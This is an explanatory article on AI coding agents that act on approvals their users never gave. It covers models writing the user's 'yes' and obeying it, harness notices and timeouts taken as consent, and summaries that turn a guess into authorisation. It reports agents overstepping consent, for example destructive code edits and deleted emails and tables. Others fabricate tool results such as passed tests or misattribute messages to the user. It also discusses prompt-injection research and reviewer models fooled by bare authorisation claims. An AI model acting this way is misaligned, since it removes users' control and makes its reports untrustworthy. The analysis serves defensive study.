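When consent is missing, the software has to hold the action until someone decides. The Antigravity user asked Google either to interrupt the model whenever a tool call is waiting or to end the turn whenever the model requests confirmation, before any tool runs. Either change would have stopped the edit without improving the model, although the first would also interrupt harmless calls such as reading a file. Instinct would need to apply its approval step to every purchase, whatever the means of payment.

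When agents exceed the consent a user gave, permissions need clearer limits. According to Robb, Meta promised to explain more plainly what "Allow Always" covers. That may help future users choose, but it wouldn't have prevented the $100 error, because Robb had already set his minimum price. To catch that kind of error, software could compare the price with the minimum before the agent sends the message.

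After a refusal, the agent should not decide what "no" means. Commenters advised bretonium to write something fuller, such as "no, do this instead". This may well work better with current models, but the same model that misread the first answer would still interpret the new one. A harness could record the "no" and block edits for that plan until the user changes their mind. It would have to block those edits however they are made, or the agent could make them with a script, as Claude Code reportedly did.

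An invented "yes" calls for a check on where the answer came from. That check would not have helped bretonium, who did write the "no" that the agent misread. Janus had not refused anything, so a model that was better at accepting refusals would not have helped in that case.

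## Why a model can take its own words for the user's

When an agent invents a "yes", the model makes two separate errors. It writes a message in the user's voice, then treats that message as something the user sent. A model can do either without the other. A model that drafts dialogue for a novelist writes other people's lines without obeying them, and a model can mistake a sentence on a web page for its user's order. Both errors usually appear within a few lines of text, so people who report invented approvals rarely distinguish them.

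### How a model comes to write the user's reply

Before developers turn a language model into an assistant, it learns to continue text of every kind, including both sides of a conversation. A commenter under *Claude Code sometimes hallucinates user messages* has often seen these base models continue writing as the user, because their input ended with the user's message. In a write-up of their paper *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) recall that OpenAI's GPT-3 (2020) might continue "What is 1+1?" with "What is 2+2?". To get an answer, people typed labels such as "User:" and "Assistant:" themselves. With ChatGPT in 2022, software began to insert role labels that users could not change.

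Later training on conversations teaches the model to answer and then stop. Developers usually score the model only on the assistant's messages, a practice called *loss masking*. This gives the model no direct practice in writing the user's part, but it doesn't necessarily lose the ability. Charles Ye, who comments on LessWrong as charlescye, suspects that models are now also trained on many chatbot conversations, labels included, at an earlier stage, where no masking would apply. If so, they learn what users tend to type after "Shall I commit this?" the same way they learn the rest of that text.

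*Beyond the Assistant Turn* (2026) tested how well 11 open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, could write a user's next message. The researchers gave each model a user's question and an assistant's answer, then had it continue under the user's label. They counted how often the result was a genuine follow-up that reacted to the conversation. In the Qwen3.5 family, the rate was near zero when the software always chose the most likely token, even for the largest model, which solved 96.8 percent of a set of school math problems. When the software sometimes chose less likely tokens, the rate reached 22 percent.

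So these models can write a plausible user message, but they often don't, even when software has started the user's turn for them. The experiment doesn't show how often a model starts such a message by itself. It tested models on mathematics, instruction following and general conversation, where a good follow-up takes some thought. "Yes, go ahead" after a request for permission is much easier to predict, and agents often ask for permission.

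If an agent asks a question and doesn't produce its stop token, generation continues, and the model may write the answer itself because an answer often follows a question in ordinary text. The model can even write "Human:" before the answer without ending its turn, because the harness checks for one particular stop token and "Human:" consists of ordinary tokens.

A model can write the markers of a user's turn within its own turn, as Cursor's staff found in the "I choose B" case. The known cases therefore don't require the explanation one LessWrong commenter proposed, that Claude had somehow broken the role labels and ended up on the user's side of them.

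GitLab, which makes software for programmers, dealt with such text by adding a separate rule. *Resolve "Add `Human:` as stop sequence for anthropic models"*, a change to its code, ends generation when an Anthropic model writes "Human:", "to prevent prompts leaking into replies". The rule catches only messages that carry this label, and nothing in Janus's account suggests that "Yes, go ahead and commit!" did. The rule would also cut off a model that had a good reason to write "Human:", such as quoting an interview.

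Other models do this too. In *Geimni 2.0 Pro Experimental Generating next User Prompt*, a thread on Google's developer forum, users reported that a Gemini model wrote their next prompt for them. One posted an example in which the invented user congratulated the model on using the context correctly, much as the invented Janus praised the agent's progress. Another told the model to write only its own responses and stop, which helped somewhat. The essay *What Claude Saw Below* describes an open-ended prompt to which Claude responded with a request to rewrite a story about a duck, and then with a dialogue between "Human" and "Assistant". Such text was an oddity in these chats, but it matters more when the model goes on to use tools.

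### Recognising a speaker by style

The best evidence on how models tell speakers apart comes from the paper by Ye and colleagues, who wanted to know whether a model internally keeps track of the role label on a piece of text or works out the speaker from other clues. They built *role probes*, simple classifiers that use the numbers a model computes for each token to estimate which role's label the token is under.

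Text under the user's label usually also sounds like a user, so a probe trained on real conversations could learn to detect either the label or the style. Ye and colleagues therefore took passages of ordinary web text that belonged to no conversation and made five copies of each, labeled as system text, user text, the model's private reasoning, the assistant's answer and tool output. Since the words were identical, a probe could tell the copies apart only by the effect of the label. For each model, they used 250 passages of 1,024 tokens and trained a probe at each layer they studied, leaving the label tokens out of the training data and controlling for position.

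For a token *t*, the probe gives a probability for each role. The probability for the user is the token's *Userness*:

Userness(*t*) = P(user | *h*ₜ)

Here *h*ₜ is the model's internal state at that token. Assistantness and Toolness work the same way.

The first test of the probes used a conversation about growing tomatoes with gpt-oss-20b, one of OpenAI's open-weight models. With the correct labels, the user's words averaged 74 percent Userness and the assistant's answers 96 percent Assistantness. Because the probes had learned only the effect of labels, removing every label should have reduced the scores to chance, but they came out at 75 and 92 percent. With the whole conversation under the user's label, the assistant's answers still scored 92 percent for Assistantness and only 1 percent for Userness.

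The researchers repeated the test on four models with 200 conversations. They kept the human-written messages, had each model write its own answers to them, and then placed everything under the tool label.

| Model | User's text, correct label: Userness | User's text, tool label: Userness | Assistant's text, correct label: Assistantness | Assistant's text, tool label: Assistantness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
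| gpt-oss-20b | 99.7% | 87.6% | 96.8% | 85.1% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 88.2% | 85.2% | 100.0% | 93.4% |
| Nemotron-3-Nano | 88.1% | 78.7% | 99.8% | 97.6% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 83.6% | 75.7% | 92.7% | 90.4% |

The scores fell by at most 12 percentage points under the tool label, but they would have been near zero if the label determined them. These models represent text that sounds like a user in much the same way as text that carries the user's label, and when style and label conflict, style has the stronger effect. Ye and colleagues call this *role confusion*.

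Besides style, a plain statement that a passage comes from the user raises its Userness, so a model that writes "Human:" in front of an invented reply may become more likely to mistake that reply for the user's. In the write-up, Ye and colleagues mention that praise such as "Great job!" has a similar effect. The invented messages in the reported cases contain many such clues. They are short, give orders, and include "please", "thanks" and "Great progress".

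### From planted text to invented replies

Ye and colleagues found that the more strongly probes classified text planted by outsiders in a model's input as a trusted speaker's, the more likely the model was to act on it. They did not study replies that a model had written itself, so applying their result to fabricated approval is an inference. They make this inference in their write-up, saying that Claude has "a known pattern" of writing user-like commands and later obeying them, and that role confusion can let models "manufacture their own approval". They link to users' reports of this but give no measurements.

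The inference is still reasonable. The same sequence gives the same probabilities for the next token whether a person, a web page or the model produced the words. The label could make a difference. An invented reply is user-like text under the assistant's label, which is the one combination the published tests leave out. They put the assistant's text under the user's label, and the user's text under the tool label. The assistant's label might work better than the others, because developers train models most heavily on text that carries it.

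A researcher could test this by taking a recorded session up to the agent's unanswered question and adding the same "yes" in several ways:

- under the user's label, as a real reply
- in the agent's own turn, in the user's style
- in the agent's own turn, in the user's style, after "Human:"
- in the agent's own turn, reworded in the agent's usual style with the same meaning

The researcher would measure the Userness of those words, let the model continue and count how often it carried out the action. In a later turn, the researcher would ask the model who had given permission. If role confusion explains the failure, Userness should stay high in the agent's own turn and drop after the rewording, and the model should then carry out the action and misattribute the permission less often.

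If the model acts just as often after the rewording, a simpler explanation is that once "Yes, go ahead" is in the text, the most natural continuation is for the agent to go ahead. The model needn't attribute the line to anyone. Inventing a reply and acting on it in the same turn is therefore weak evidence of a speaker attribution error. Dwyer's agent later told him that the message was his, which is stronger evidence because the question there was specifically who had spoken.

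Outsiders can run the full experiment on open-weight models but not on Claude, the model in most of the reported cases, because only Anthropic can read Claude's internal states. The four models in the table are also fairly small, and Ye and colleagues leave larger ones to future work.

The probes also may not measure what drives a model's behaviour. On LessWrong, charlescye agreed with a critic that they detect a downstream effect of the model's role judgement and not its cause. His team had tried to change models' behaviour by pushing their internal states in the directions the probes had found, but the promising first results did not hold up. He still defends the causal claim, citing a different experiment. When the planted text stayed the same and only its stated sender changed, the probe scores and the model's behaviour changed together. He argues that any hidden factor behind both would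 have to be the model's perception of the role or a part of it. That is plausible, but a heading such as "User:" may also mark what follows as an instruction, and a model might act on it for that reason without any view about the speaker. The experiment with the invented "yes" would have the same weakness, so it would need versions that mark the text as an instruction without naming the user.

### The harness or the model

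Dwyer's first theory was that the harness, Claude Code, mislabeled the model's internal reasoning as messages from the user. That would explain why the agent said "that was your message" so confidently, since the record it was reading would have shown the message as the user's.

His theory doesn't fit the wording of the messages well. If a harness had only put the wrong label on a model's reasoning, the messages would read like reasoning, which usually refers to the user in the third person, with phrases such as "The user wants". The invented messages are instead addressed to the agent, and they contain thanks and new decisions.

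The model must at least have written the words, because no harness contains a stock sentence about decodeFloat or about leaving Dwyer's typos as they are. Cursor's "Implement the plan as specified" is an exception, since it was a stock sentence. In the flight search, the invented answer and the agent's response to it were in the same reply, so the harness could not normally have relabeled anything in between.

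It is harder to tell whether the model or the harness caused the denial about the typos, because it came in a later turn, after the harness had rebuilt the model's input. If the harness sent the invented message back under the assistant's label, the model misread it. If the harness used the user's label, the model read the message correctly and Dwyer's first theory was partly right. No one can tell which happened without the raw input.

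Reports from other products made Dwyer less sure of his theory. They also make it unlikely that the cause is a fault in Claude Code alone, though they don't rule out faults in harnesses in general. In the "I choose B" case, the model made the first mistake, and the editor then allowed its text to be mistaken for a message from the user. The most likely explanation for fabricated approval as a whole is that models write the replies and harnesses differ in how easily they allow those replies to be mistaken for the user's.

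### Whether long conversations make it worse

Dwyer's readers expected the error near the model's input limit, a stretch they called the "Dumb Zone". Dwyer says this "does seem" to be a pattern but gives no session lengths. In the Gemini thread, one user noticed that every case they had seen involved long context, and guessed that the model had trained on too many examples of that kind.

Nobody appears to have published a measurement of how often models invent user replies at different conversation lengths. Even if invented replies are more common in long sessions, length itself may have little to do with it. A long session contains more questions, automatic messages and tool calls, so it offers more opportunities for the error even if the risk per question never changes. Compaction near the context limit could also cause the error.

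Ye and colleagues found that in gpt-oss-20b, the probes' score for system text depended mainly on position. Unlabeled text at the start of the input scored close to 100 percent, while a real system prompt moved to the hundredth token scored about 5 percent. Position can therefore override a label, but this effect appeared at the beginning of the input, far from the context limit, and involved the system's role rather than the user's.

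They also saw that when a passage imitated a model's reasoning, its score as reasoning started low and rose as the passage went on. They hypothesize that confusion may build up over long exposure to text that imitates a role. If so, a long invented message should cause more trouble than a short one. This differs slightly from the readers' claim, and a dozen or so words were enough for Janus's agent.

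A direct test would put the same unanswered question at, say, 10, 50 and 90 percent of the input limit, with the same number of earlier questions each time and no summary. Until someone runs it, starting a new chat is an easy precaution with little evidence behind it.

### Training models to rank instructions by source

Developers already train models to follow a ranking of roles like the one in the gpt-oss format, known as the *instruction hierarchy*. Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, present OpenAI's recent work on it. Their order is system, developer, user, tool. The rule starts with the set *B*₀ of all possible responses and goes down the ranks. Each rank's instructions allow a set of responses *C*ᵢ, and the model should narrow its options as follows:

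*B*ᵢ = *B*ᵢ₋₁ ∩ *C*ᵢ if the two sets have any response in common; otherwise *B*ᵢ = *B*ᵢ₋₁

The model follows a lower-ranked instruction only if doing so doesn't break a higher-ranked one. If the developer forbids deleting backups and a web page contains an instruction to delete them, the model can't obey both and should ignore the one on the web page.

The training tasks are deliberately easy. A high-ranked message might require the word "kiwi" in every response, and a second model writes a lower-ranked message designed to make the first model break the rule. A short program then checks the response, so no one has to judge it. Guo and colleagues trained GPT-5-Mini, a small OpenAI model from 2025, on many such conflicts. They also included harmless requests that only looked forbidden, so that the model would not learn to refuse everything.

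| Measure | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Average robustness on 16 benchmarks | 84.1% | 94.1% |
| Success rate of people who kept adapting their attacks | 36.2% | 11.7% |
| Unsafe behaviour with a safety policy in the system message | 6.6% | 0.7% |
| Win rate in chat against OpenAI's older o1 model | 71% | 66% |
| User preference score | 0.46 | 0.40 |

The gains extended to kinds of task outside the training, though chat quality fell slightly. The finished model was still not secure. When Guo and colleagues trained an attacking model against it, the attacker's success rate started low and climbed steadily. A second model that checked the responses slowed the increase.

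For fabricated approval, the more basic problem is that the training teaches a model how much weight to give each source but relies on labels to identify the source. The order in *IH-Challenge* doesn't include the assistant's own earlier words, although OpenAI's gpt-oss format ranks them below the user's. A model that mistakes its own "yes" for the user's can apply the hierarchy perfectly and still act without approval. An invented "yes" often creates no conflict for the hierarchy to resolve, because the agent has just proposed the action and no one has forbidden it.

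The hierarchy can make matters worse. In the version that Guo and colleagues gave to their checking model, the later of two conflicting instructions of equal rank takes precedence. An invented approval always comes after the user's real instructions. If bjackman's agent took its own "Yes, go ahead" for bjackman's, this rule would let that message override the all-caps order not to write any code.

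One result suggests that training could also help a model recognize who wrote a message. The trained model did better against messages that falsely claimed to come from the system, a trick its training had not included. It had apparently learned to discount false claims about the speaker, at least in messages from someone other than the model itself.

How a model ranks sources is connected to how it recognises them. Ye and colleagues gave gpt-oss-20b 160 prompts in which the system and user instructions conflicted. The balance between the model's system and user scores, measured before it wrote anything, predicted which instruction it would follow. This prediction had an AUC (an accuracy measure where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect) of 0.74, compared with 0.59 for a prediction based on input length. Some failures to obey the right party therefore seem to begin with a mistake about who is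 speaking.

*Improving Instruction Hierarchy by Learning from Goal-Goal Conflicts* (2026) covers a wider range of conflicts and trains models to treat a high-ranked instruction as a function and a low-ranked one as data for it to process. Like the earlier work, it addresses conflicts between messages of different rank, not cases where the user has sent no answer.

A training set aimed at fabricated approval could use the same method. Each task would contain an open question and a user-like reply in the agent's own turn, and would reward the model for stopping to wait. A short program could grade this by checking whether the model called the tool. The set would also need tasks with real user replies, or the model might learn to ignore every "yes".

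## When silence or an automatic message is taken for a yes

While an agent waits for an answer, any new message restarts it, even one the user didn't send. The message may be an automatic notification from the harness, for example that a background job has ended. The harness may also insert a *stand-in answer*, which is text that takes the place of a reply the user never sent.

### A notice in the user's place

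Issue 44778 in Anthropic's public tracker for Claude Code describes how a notice can become a "yes":

1. The agent starts a slow command in the background, asks the user a question in plain text and ends its turn.
2. The command finishes while the question is still open.
3. The harness writes a notice about the command and adds it to the conversation under the user's role label.
4. The harness calls the model, whose input now ends with a question and a message labeled as the user's.
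5. The model reads that message as the reply and goes ahead.

Janus's agent, which wrote "Yes, go ahead and commit!" after several such notices, fits this sequence. The agent in the LessWrong excerpt about CLAUDE.md does too.

An unofficial copy of the program's code, *source dump of claude code*, supports the third step. It contains instructions for a mode in which one agent coordinates several workers. According to these instructions, the workers' results arrive as user-role messages, which "look like user messages but are not", and the model can recognise them by their opening tag. In the sample session that follows, the results even appear under the heading "User:". Whoever wrote this knew that the two could be confused and relied on the model to tell them apart. Notices about background commands in an ordinary session presumably also arrive as user-role messages.

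The notice's role label may matter less than the fact that the notice restarts the model. In the models that Ye and colleagues tested, style mattered more than the role label, and a block of tagged status information doesn't sound like a user. But the notice starts a model that would otherwise have stayed idle, and the model's own unanswered question comes just before the notice. A harness could hold notices until the user replies, but then the agent couldn't use the results of a finished job while the user was away.

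Messages can also get mixed up in the other direction. In a proposed code fix from February, timvisher-dd (2026) describes a fault in programs that run Claude through Anthropic's developer kit. The user typed "yes", but the program was still working through leftover output from a background task, and the model responded to that instead. *Raw xml pre-filled message after /loop* records that a user of Cursor's command-line version found an internal notice in the box where users type. Cursor's staff said the notice had not been sent. If the user had pressed Enter, it would presumably have gone to the model as the user's own message.

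### Anthropic's changes to automatic messages

In version 2.1.183 of Claude Code, Anthropic fixed a fault that made the harness treat scheduled tasks and webhooks (automatic messages from other online services) as keyboard input. The harness now classes them as task notifications, and in auto mode they can no longer approve a pending action.

The problem was the messages' *provenance*, the record of who said something and whether anyone verified it. Auto mode's reviewing model checks the user's messages for permission, so it could conceivably have treated a webhook about a colleague approving a code change as approval typed by the user.

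Version 2.1.198, released on 1 July 2026, probably made automatic notices more common. From that version on, subagents, the helpers that an agent starts for parts of a job, run in the background by default and notify the main agent when they finish. Anthropic's release notes, *v2.1.198*, also state that an agent's message never counts as the user's approval.

Anthropic reworded the background notices a few days later, in version 2.1.205. It says the change is meant to prevent agents from acting on "fabricated in-transcript approvals". The same release stops agents in auto mode from tampering with the files that store a session's transcript, where an agent could otherwise plant an approval.

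The rewording in 2.1.205 is a weaker fix than the change in 2.1.183 because it relies on the model heeding an added sentence, whereas 2.1.183 changed how the software classifies a message. Anthropic has given no figures on how often agents acted on the old notices or still act on the new ones.

### The 60-second timer

Version 2.1.198 also changed AskUserQuestion, the multiple-choice question tool, but the release notes don't mention this in any of their more than 30 entries. The developer Olaf Alders analysed the program's code and published his findings on 17 July. nocode.tech's *Claude Code Just Auto-Approved Actions While You Were AFK* summarises them.

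If the user did not respond within 60 seconds, the tool told the model that the user had not responded and might be away, and instructed it to "Proceed using your best judgment based on the context so far". A countdown appeared only for the last 20 seconds. Until then, the dialog looked like an ordinary question that would wait for an answer. If the user answered only some parts of a question before leaving, the harness submitted those answers and the model guessed the rest.

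The timer did not apply to permission prompts or plan approvals, so "auto-approved actions" in the article's title is too strong. But some users switch permission checks off or approve deployment commands in advance. If an agent set up this way asks whether to deploy to the test server or the live one, that question is the user's last chance to stop the deployment.

On 2 July, Aleksey Nogin reported the behaviour as issue 73125, which received 384 thumbs-up reactions and 143 comments. Within an hour, a commenter had found an undocumented variable that controlled the timer. About two days after the report, Anthropic released version 2.1.200, in which questions wait for an answer by default. Users can still choose a timeout of 60 seconds, five minutes or ten minutes.

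Not everyone heard that the default timeout had changed to "never". A programmer's blog post of 9 July, *Make Claude Code wait for your answer again* (2026), describes an agent that answered its own questions three times in one session while the author was thinking. The author recommends setting the timeout to "never", but that setting requires version 2.1.200, where it was already the default, so updating should have been enough.

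Sources disagree about what the model received when the time ran out. According to Tsukuboshi (2026), in *I investigated the automatic continuation setting (askUserQuestionTimeout)*, the harness adopts whichever option is highlighted at that moment, and the model might then take that option for the user's choice. But nocode.tech quotes a message informing the model that nobody answered. The quoted message is the better evidence because it comes from the program's code and agrees with Anthropic's description, in which the model proceeds on its own judgment. On that account, the user's consent was missing, but it was invented only if the agent went on to claim that the user had chosen.

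### The case for and against a timer

Thariq Shihipar of the Claude Code team, who made both the tool and this change, explained the timer on Hacker News. He said many users had told him that questions were unexpectedly blocking long jobs, and that feedback on the timer inside Anthropic was good. He apologised for the rollout and said the timer should have been optional from the start and listed among the changes. He also wrote that he "did not really intend AskUserQuestion to be a safety gate", but it had become one for some users.

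The problem he wanted to solve is real. One user in the discussion had left projects to run for hours and come back to find that Claude had asked a question early on and then waited. Some questions also aren't worth asking. In *A Fireside Chat with Cat and Thariq from the Claude Code team*, an interview published by Willison (2026), Cat Wu says people dislike it when the agent finishes two of five parts and asks whether to continue. Her team is building tests to catch this. Such tests would also need to include questions that the agent should ask, or they could favour a model that never asks.

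A minute is not long, though, to read and consider a question about unfamiliar code, and someone running several agents can easily miss the question. A commenter also pointed out that the question tool can be a last defence against *prompt injection*, in which someone hides instructions in material the agent reads, because it gives the user the final say.

An agent that waits too long for a reply wastes hours at worst, while a wrong guess may do no harm or may destroy something the user needs. The possible harm depends on the question, and a single timer for all questions doesn't account for that. An agent can reasonably proceed after a timeout when choosing between two chart styles, but not when choosing which database to clear.

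If the timer is optional, a user who turns it on has agreed in advance that the model may decide when they don't respond. That is real permission, though broad. In 2.1.198, the harness let the model decide for users who didn't know the timer existed.

An agent can avoid stalling without treating silence as permission. On 6 November, Anthropic (2026) added a setting that makes the harness deny any tool call that would otherwise wait at a permission prompt, after which the agent continues its turn. Three days later, Anthropic also closed off an undocumented timeout field in AskUserQuestion. In unattended sessions and in applications built on Claude Code, the harness now rejects any answer from the surrounding program that sets this field.

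### Timeouts in Codex and Cursor

Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, has a similar timer. Mercer (2026), in *Codex Auto-Answers Questions?*, explains that Codex's question tool has an optional time limit, after which the application may settle the question without the user. The model sets this limit when it calls the tool, so the agent can give its own user a deadline. Mercer's guide covers plan-mode questions that Codex answers itself after 60 seconds, and treats approval prompts for commands and file edits as a separate matter.

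As of 31 July, Codex had no setting to turn the timer off, and a request for one was still open. Mercer suggests instructing Codex to leave the field out, which works for only some users. A more dependable method is a hook that deletes the field before the question reaches the application. A company that sells tools for agents published this advice under a pen name, but readers can test it by leaving a harmless question unanswered for 75 seconds. In the discussion with Thariq, a commenter claimed that OpenAI was refusing to let users disable the timer, and that some had built their own versions of Codex to get around it.

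Cursor's timeout gave the model a false report. In *askTool timeout causes incorrect behavior*, from June 2026, a user describes losing half-typed answers when time ran out. The question panel stayed open, but the model ignored anything submitted there. Cursor's staff replied that recent versions no longer skipped questions. The user then ran three tests: leaving the panel alone, typing part of an answer, and selecting option A without confirming it.

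All three timed out, and each time the agent received the message "Questions skipped by the user, continue with the information you already have". The user had not skipped any questions, and had already picked an option in the last test. Staff called the result an anomaly and passed it to their engineers.

A lost connection could produce the same message. In *`AskQuestion` tool can return synthetic skip string with highly variable, unpredictable delay*, Cursor's staff confirmed that when the connection dropped during a question, the editor recorded an empty result and converted it into the message about skipping. This happened after 44 seconds in one case and three hours in another. A user who saw the message in the log could not tell it from a real skip.

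By August, Cursor was waiting for users to answer its questions, and one user reported this as a fault. The report, *Freezes on “Asking Questions” During Long Runs*, describes a session that appeared frozen. Staff explained that the turn pauses until the user answers or skips. Users of the timed versions had asked for the agent to wait, so a clearer signal that a question is open would help.

### False approvals from the software

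The most direct failure of this kind is a tool reporting approval that the user never gave. AI Productivity's *Claude Code Bug Let Planning Tool Execute Destructive Code Changes Without Consent* covers a user's report to Anthropic about ExitPlanMode, the tool Claude uses to submit a plan for approval. During a session in Cowork, another Anthropic product for agent work, the tool reportedly returned a message that the user had approved the plan. The user had not approved it, and the agent then made destructive changes to the user's code.

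The article is a second-hand account of one person's report, and it doesn't include the tool's response, a description of the damage or a reply from Anthropic. The claim is plausible because Cursor's plan mode started work in a similar way, but the report doesn't show how the false approval arose. An accidental keystroke could have produced the same response.

Accidental clicks can also be taken for a yes. Two people in the Hacker News discussion with Thariq said that Claude Code had treated mouse clicks as answers when they were only trying to bring the terminal window to the front. One said the click was nowhere near the question. In such a case, the harness records an approval, and the model receives the same input as if the user had meant to approve.

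Software can also change an answer after the user has given it. Until 9 November, a hook that ran after a tool call in Cowork's cloud sessions could replace the user's answer to a question or the plan in ExitPlanMode's result, and the model could take the altered version for the user's decision. Anthropic then changed the sessions so that the model reads the originals. There is no sign that such a hook caused the reported false approval.

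The same kind of fault can produce a false "no". OrchestKit, an add-on for Claude Code, documents a problem in version 2.1.139 in which the question tool returned "User declined to answer questions", apparently because of an input-handling fault. The procedure that had asked the question then stopped. That wastes the user's time, but the agent does nothing the user hadn't approved.

### Invention after cancelled tool calls

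Sometimes the harness returns no output from a tool call, and the model invents it. *Why does Claude Code's Opus 4.8 fabricate tool results?* (yurukusa, 2026) collects reports of this from Anthropic's tracker. Claude Code can run several tool calls at once. When one fails, the harness may cancel the others, whose results come back empty or marked as cancelled. Opus 4.8 then sometimes wrote the output it expected, such as a passed test, as though the tool had run.

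In issue 63538, the model reportedly invented a user instruction and tool output. In issue 63884, it started describing results before the parallel tasks had finished. Some users said the problem went away when they returned to Opus 4.7.

An unanswered question leaves a similar gap, and a model that makes up a missing test result could make up a missing "yes" for the same reason. No one has tested whether the two failures have a common cause, and there is little evidence for either explanation. yurukusa, who sells a handbook on false claims of success by Claude Code, presents the gap-filling account as settled, but it is based on users' reports, with no controlled comparison.

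These cases still differ from the false approvals above. An empty result contains no information about the user's wishes, so an instruction that appears after it comes from the model alone. The harness is responsible only for leaving the result unclear.

### Instructions not to ask

The harness can also discourage the model from asking questions from the start. In *Proceed Without Asking*, Milco looked into why Claude Code kept acting in ways nobody had approved, and found a relevant passage in the system prompt, the standing instructions that the harness gives the model. According to the passage, the user isn't watching and can't answer questions during the task. The next instruction is: "For reversible actions that follow from the original request, proceed without asking." The model should stop only for destructive actions or real changes of scope.

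Milco was watching and could answer, so the passage was wrong about the user. Milco also found the passage in the installed program, but the harness adds it to the prompt only under certain conditions, which remain unclear. The passage appeared on Milco's own computer, where Claude Code was in manual mode. On a work account, the agent said its prompt had no such passage, though an agent's account of its own instructions is weak evidence.

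The passage makes sense for a job that runs overnight, and it keeps a limit on destructive actions. It causes problems when the harness uses it while someone is at the keyboard. "Reversible" is also a broad term that covers both a commit and a large rewrite that the user never wanted and has to read through before undoing. Milco responded by adding a rule to CLAUDE.md that cancels the passage, states that the user is present, and requires the agent to end its turn whenever it pauses for a decision.

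An agent that follows the passage neither asks for approval nor claims to have it, so it hasn't fabricated one. The passage could still make fabrication more likely by presenting an unanswered question as an obstacle to the work. A developer could test this by giving the model the same unanswered question with and without the passage and counting how often it goes ahead.

### Whether the model is at fault

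If the harness sends the model a message that the user approved an action, and nothing else in the record suggests otherwise, the model makes no mistake by treating the approval as real. Real approvals arrive in the same form, so a model that rejected such messages couldn't act on real ones either. When the message is false, as it almost certainly was in Cursor's plan mode, the fault is in the software.

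Few of the messages described above contain a "yes". A status notice means only that a job has ended, and "No response" means that nobody answered. The instruction telling the model to use its best judgment lets it choose between approaches, but doesn't mean that the user agreed to anything. Even when the user really did skip the question, they only declined to answer, so an agent that asked whether to delete a folder still has no permission to delete it.

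| Case | What the model received | Main fault if the agent acts as though the user agreed |
|---|---|---|
| Background notice | A status report under the user's label | The model's misreading, which the label encourages |
| Claude Code timer | A report that nobody answered, with leave to use its judgment | The harness for letting it continue; the model if it claims a "yes" |
| Codex timer | An answer chosen without the user | The harness, if it presents the answer as the user's |
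| Cursor timeout or lost connection | A false report that the user had skipped the question | Both, because the report is false and a skip is not a "yes" |
| ExitPlanMode, as reported | A statement that the user had approved | The harness |
| Cancelled tool calls | Empty or cancelled results | The model |

An agent can also have good reason to doubt a clear approval. If the user has just written "don't start until I'm back" and a tool then reports that the user approved the plan, the two messages conflict. The agent should ask again, without relying on the same tool, before doing anything it can't undo. The user who reported Cursor's lost-connection fault did this by telling the agent to ignore the message about skipping, repeat its question as ordinary text and end its turn. This had worked up to the time of the report.

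## How summaries and handoffs turn an unverified approval into a fact

An agent can act on a false approval that it read in a summary or saved note. A model may have introduced the error days earlier, when it wrote that text. Long-running agents often work from such text because harnesses compact long sessions, agents keep memory files between sessions, and one agent may brief another in a short handoff note.

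### One approval in four stages

In an invented example, a user tells an agent on Monday, "Those old tables are probably dead weight, but I'd want to ask finance first." The agent makes a note and moves on to other work.

| Stage | Text or action | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's note | "The user may be fine with deleting the old tables" | The condition about finance is gone |
| Summary after compaction | "User is fine with deletion" | A guess has become a fact, and "the old tables" has become deletion in general |
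| Memory file | "Deletion approved" | An attitude has become a decision, with no record of who made it |
| New session on Thursday | The agent runs a command that deletes the tables | The decision has become an action |

On Thursday, the user asks only for more space in the database. The agent finds "Deletion approved" in its memory and deletes the tables. This meets all four conditions for a fabricated approval, although each rewrite is the kind of shortening a person might make in meeting notes. The biggest change is from "fine with" to "approved", because people can be fine with something and still expect to be asked first. Someone reading Thursday's log would see a good reason for the command, and would need Monday's conversation to find out that the reason is false.

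Similar cases have occurred in real use. *LLM Agent Authorization Across Context Compaction* (Fei, Fei and colleagues, 2026) cites a Codex user's report that a summary turned the assistant's own plan into the user's authorisation. A summary can also lose a restriction. *Agent Memory Is a Surface for Endogenous Authorization Laundering* (Cerruti, Okamoto and Erol, 2026) mentions an email agent that, during compaction in February 2026, lost its owner's instruction to confirm before acting. It then deleted over two hundred messages that the owner had only asked it to review.

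### Removing the word "unverified"

Hu (2026), in *Silence Is Endorsement*, measured how much difference a lost caveat makes. Hu wrote 40 risky actions that would be acceptable with real authorisation, such as giving a contractor temporary access to a data dashboard, and 16 safe ones. A *reviewer model*, which approves or refuses actions much like the one in Claude Code's auto mode, saw each action with one of four notes:

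- no claim about authorisation
- "(UNVERIFIED) Planner-Agent asserts that this action is authorized"
- "this action is authorized"
- "VERIFIED: this action is authorized"

The action and the claim stayed the same, so any difference between the second and third notes comes from the words around the claim. Hu tested nine open-weight models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters and two larger services, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and GPT-4o-mini. These are some of the approval rates for the risky actions:

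| Reviewer model | No claim | Marked unverified | Marker removed | Marked verified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 24.3% | 5.2% | 60.1% | 60.9% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 75.1% | 8.9% | 97.5% | 97.8% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 39.5% | 6.0% | 98.5% | 100% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 77.0% | 48.0% | 99.5% | 100% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 4.0% | 99.4% | 99.8% | 100% |

Without the marker, a bare claim of authorisation worked about as well as a verified one. Qwen2.5-14B approved 75.1 percent of the risky actions with no claim, so the bare claim added about 22 points, and the marker accounts for the rest of the difference between marked and unmarked claims. Qwen2.5-3B refused nearly everything until it read that another agent had asserted authorisation, then approved nearly everything despite the marker, so keeping the marker would make no difference for a model like that.

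Removing the marker also removed the name of the agent that made the claim. In a separate test, Hu replaced "UNVERIFIED" with "requester-reported", and Qwen2.5-14B approved 87 percent of the risky actions, compared with 16 percent under the original marker. Naming the source did little to stop this model from approving risky actions unless the note also marked the claim as unverified.

### Where the caveat disappears

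Hu then passed marked claims through ordinary summarising and memory steps, with no instruction to remove anything. Two stronger models judged the results. The authorisation appeared as plain fact in 10 to 13 percent of the summaries, depending on the judge. The memory steps compressed the text more, and the authorisation appeared as plain fact in 36 to 90 percent of their outputs, depending on the model.

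After a summariser and a memory step in a row had removed the marker, three reviewer models approved 57 to 81 percent of the risky actions and rejected none of the safe ones. With the marker intact, they had approved at most 5 percent of the risky actions but rejected 47 to 100 percent of the safe ones. The marker made the reviewers more cautious about both kinds of action, but they were poor at telling risky actions from safe ones with or without it.

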